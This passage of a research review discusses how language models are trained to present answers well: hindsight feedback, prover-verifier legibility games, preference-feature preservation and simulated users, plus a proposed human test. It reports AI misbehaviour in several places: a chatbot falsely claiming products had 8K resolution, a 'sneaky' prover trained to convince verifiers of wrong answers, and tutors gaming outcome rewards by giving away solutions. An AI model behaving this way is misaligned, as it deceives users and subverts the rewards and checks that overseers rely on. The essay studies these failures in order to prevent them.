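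| Rating after learning how it turned out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed a large difference in outcomes. But much of that difference probably came from the content of the answers. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The experiment shows that training on hindsight feedback can discourage false claims, but not that it preserves helpful wording. In principle it should preserve it, because a clearer comparison of products would be rated higher if it led to better purchases.

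A simulated judge provided all the training ratings, and the simulation covers only what its designers thought to include. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so feedback like theirs would not show when a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses users' follow-up messages in real conversations as hindsight for training a model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its reply with and without the complaint in its context, and discourages words that the complaint makes less likely. Collecting this feedback takes little extra work because users write such messages anyway, but the method catches only problems they notice, and someone who is about to take the wrong dose may just thank the model.

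### Answers that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to reward answers whose mistakes are easy to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. When they trained a model only to get school mathematics right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

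The team, then at OpenAI, trained two models in turn:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, and the cycle repeats.

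Over the rounds of training, people got better at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the trained model solved many more problems than the original. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

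People also got worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed. A very small verifier made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to follow. The method also requires problems with known answers, which rules out most requests for advice.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. They train one, the solver, only for correctness, and the other, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with their version of the original game got 22.3%. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the model trained with the older method had no room to reason before writing its solution.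 Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of the loss.

Dividing the work between a solver and a translator makes sense for presentation more generally, and Google's rewriting system did something similar with finished texts. But the translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, including when it was wrong. When the answer is wrong, clear wording protects readers only if it exposes the mistake. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

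### Keeping the preferred mix, or letting readers choose

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that arises when developers repeatedly train a model on its own answers. The feature preferred most often in one round becomes more common in the next, until it crowds out the others.

The researchers had GPT-4o infer which features decided each of 10,000 recorded choices, from a list of 25 that includes clarity, conciseness and format. A classifier then assigns features to new requests, and the method adjusts the assignments so that each feature keeps its original share. For example, if clarity was the deciding style feature in 40% of the original choices, 40% of new requests come with an instruction to be clear.

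After four rounds, the new method's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for a standard method and 1,689 for that method with a length penalty. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers, adjusted for length, was also slightly higher (15.2%, compared with 13.1% and 12.2%). The new method therefore limited length without targeting it or treating any feature as spurious.

The method's weakness is that it preserves what people approved of, whether or not it helped them. If people often chose flattering answers, the method would keep flattery at its original level. GPT-4o also had to guess the reasons for each choice, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Kim and colleagues didn't measure outcomes for readers.

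Letting readers choose a style avoids the need for one that suits everyone. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people a chatbot with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

The models they tested, all from 2025, struggled to produce distinct levels. On 98 science questions, the best model increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step only 46% of the time. Most of its failures came between the top two levels, for postdoctoral and senior researchers, where the right amount of jargon is debatable. A slider is useful when readers can tell which level they need. Planorama's participants gained little from choosing their own plans, which is a reason to doubt that readers can, although a slider lets them switch levels after trying one.

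### Can simulated readers replace people?

Simulated readers would make these methods much cheaper, but so far they have been poor substitutes for people. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 96 people on intensive care discharge summaries. 30% of the people called one long, technical summary somewhat or extremely difficult, while GPT-4, playing patients from various backgrounds, called it easy every time.

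These difficulty ratings don't show how much anyone misunderstood. But the error is worrying, because a developer who relied on the simulation would see no reason to simplify the summary. On questions about the summaries' content, GPT-4 matched 88% of the answers typical of more educated people and 72% of those typical of less educated people, who may need simpler text most.

Newer tests have found similar problems. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used an earlier experiment in which people saw the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. When an answer about college mathematics began confidently, people relied on it 90% of the time. One small model playing the user relied on it 5% of the time, and another 95%.

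In a more careful version of the test, the most accurate model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across 15 conditions. A larger model ranked the conditions much as people did (a correlation of 0.87) but was off by 31 points. A model that ranks conditions well might help a developer decide what to test first, though Wang and Hu caution that their study doesn't establish this. They tested open models well behind the current best models, which may do better.

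In other settings, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concluded that simulated users are unreliable.

The experiment on AI-written posts is the most useful evidence here because it measured the effect of replacing volunteers' decisions with a language model's. When the researchers used the same number of decisions from a model playing a person, people's accuracy fell to 55.1%, probably because the model was too good at the task. It identified 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for real people, so its decisions were little help in learning which hints help someone who can't already tell.

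But the successful version also used a simulated reader, the small network trained on the volunteers' decisions. It correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about new posts, close to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 72.9%. Simulation therefore seems able to extend human data from the same task, but not replace it.

### A proposed test

None of these methods tells a developer whether a particular feature, such as a numbered list, deserves credit. The following test is a proposal for finding out:

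1. Write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of questions.
2. Make a copy of every answer that differs only in the feature.
3. Randomly assign each person one of the four versions, and let her act on the answer or reject it.
4. Keep the feature if it raises success with correct answers without raising acceptance of incorrect ones.

Success means doing the task properly, for instance stating the right dose, because a reader can accept a correct answer and still misunderstand it. Here are invented results for two features:

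| Feature | Success with correct answers | Acceptance of incorrect answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 62% → 71% | 48% → 45% | Passes |
| Confident opening | 62% → 68% | 48% → 60% | Fails |

A developer who tested only correct answers, or looked only at overall accuracy, would keep both features. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the confident opening raises overall accuracy by 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 12 = 4.2 percentage points, even though it lowers accuracy by 12 points when the assistant is wrong.

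Of the two real features that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied in 2025, links to sources would probably pass and explanations would fail.

The rule may be too strict for clarity. A wrong dose is easier to follow when it is clearly worded, so plain wording could fail the rule just because it makes answers easier to follow. One response is to weigh the extra successes against the extra wrong answers accepted. With the numbers above, the confident opening does more harm than good only if the harm of accepting one wrong answer is more than 4.5 times the benefit of one extra success (5.4 ÷ 1.2). That is probably not true of film recommendations, but it could easily be true of drug doses.

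A small trial that finds no clear rise in acceptance doesn't show that the feature is safe. The developer should decide beforehand how large a rise to tolerate, say 2 points, and run the trial until it can rule out anything larger.

### Why the results should be split by knowledge

An average can hide opposite effects on different readers. Suppose half the people in the test of numbered steps were novices and half were experts:

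| Numbered steps | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with correct answers | 46% → 66% | 78% → 76% | 62% → 71% |
| Acceptance of incorrect answers | 60% → 66% | 36% → 24% | 48% → 45% |

Showing steps passes on average but fails for both novices and experts. Novices follow the steps more successfully, including the wrong ones. Experts use them to find mistakes but gain nothing when the answer is right. A developer might still show steps to both groups, but novices would also need something that helps them catch errors, such as a link to a source.

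These numbers are invented, but readers often differ in which presentation helps them. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) describes a study in which simplifying health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people who had less education or limited English. In the biology experiment, students who knew more did better with the less explicit text. Researchers should measure people's knowledge before they read anything, because the answer could change how much they know.

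### Cost, delay and manipulation

With the invented numbers for numbered steps, the proposed test would need roughly 4,000 people if each judges one answer. An 80% chance of detecting the 9-point gain would take about 430 people per version. Ruling out a 2-point rise in acceptance would take about 1,560 per version, if acceptance really falls by 3 points. The test would need more people if novices and experts each need a reliable result.

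No developer could test every feature for every task and audience. But debiasing methods mostly target a handful of features, such as length, lists and bold type. A developer could test those on a few common tasks and then use a correction such as null-space projection only on the features that fail.

Many outcomes are also known too late to guide training. It can take months to learn whether a patient kept taking her tablets. A quick measure, such as whether she can state the dose, is a reasonable substitute only if it predicts the later outcome, and the trial of redesigned medicine labels gives some reason to doubt that it does.

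*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) shows that rewarding short-term results can discourage teaching methods that take longer to work. The researchers rewarded AI tutors for how much a simulated student improved. The tutors learned to ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, but they stopped reducing their help over time, a method that helps only over several problems.

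Training on an outcome also encourages a model to raise the measure by any means. An earlier method retested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could score well most easily by giving the answer away. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new problem and hid everything the tutor had said. If the student's success rate rose from 40% to 70%, the reward was (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, before a deduction for long replies.

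Even then, the tutors gave away solutions in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either. Macina and colleagues had to add a penalty for giving away the solution and another for saying anything false. They used no human students, so we don't know whether people learn more from these tutors.

With real readers, the shortcuts could be worse. A model rewarded when patients take their tablets might learn to exaggerate the danger of missing one, and a model rewarded for sales might learn to hide defects. The proposed test would catch some of these tactics, because pressure that persuades people regardless of the facts should also make them accept more wrong answers. It can't catch a tactic that nobody thought to test, so developers would still need to check what a trained model tells people as well as what those people do afterwards.
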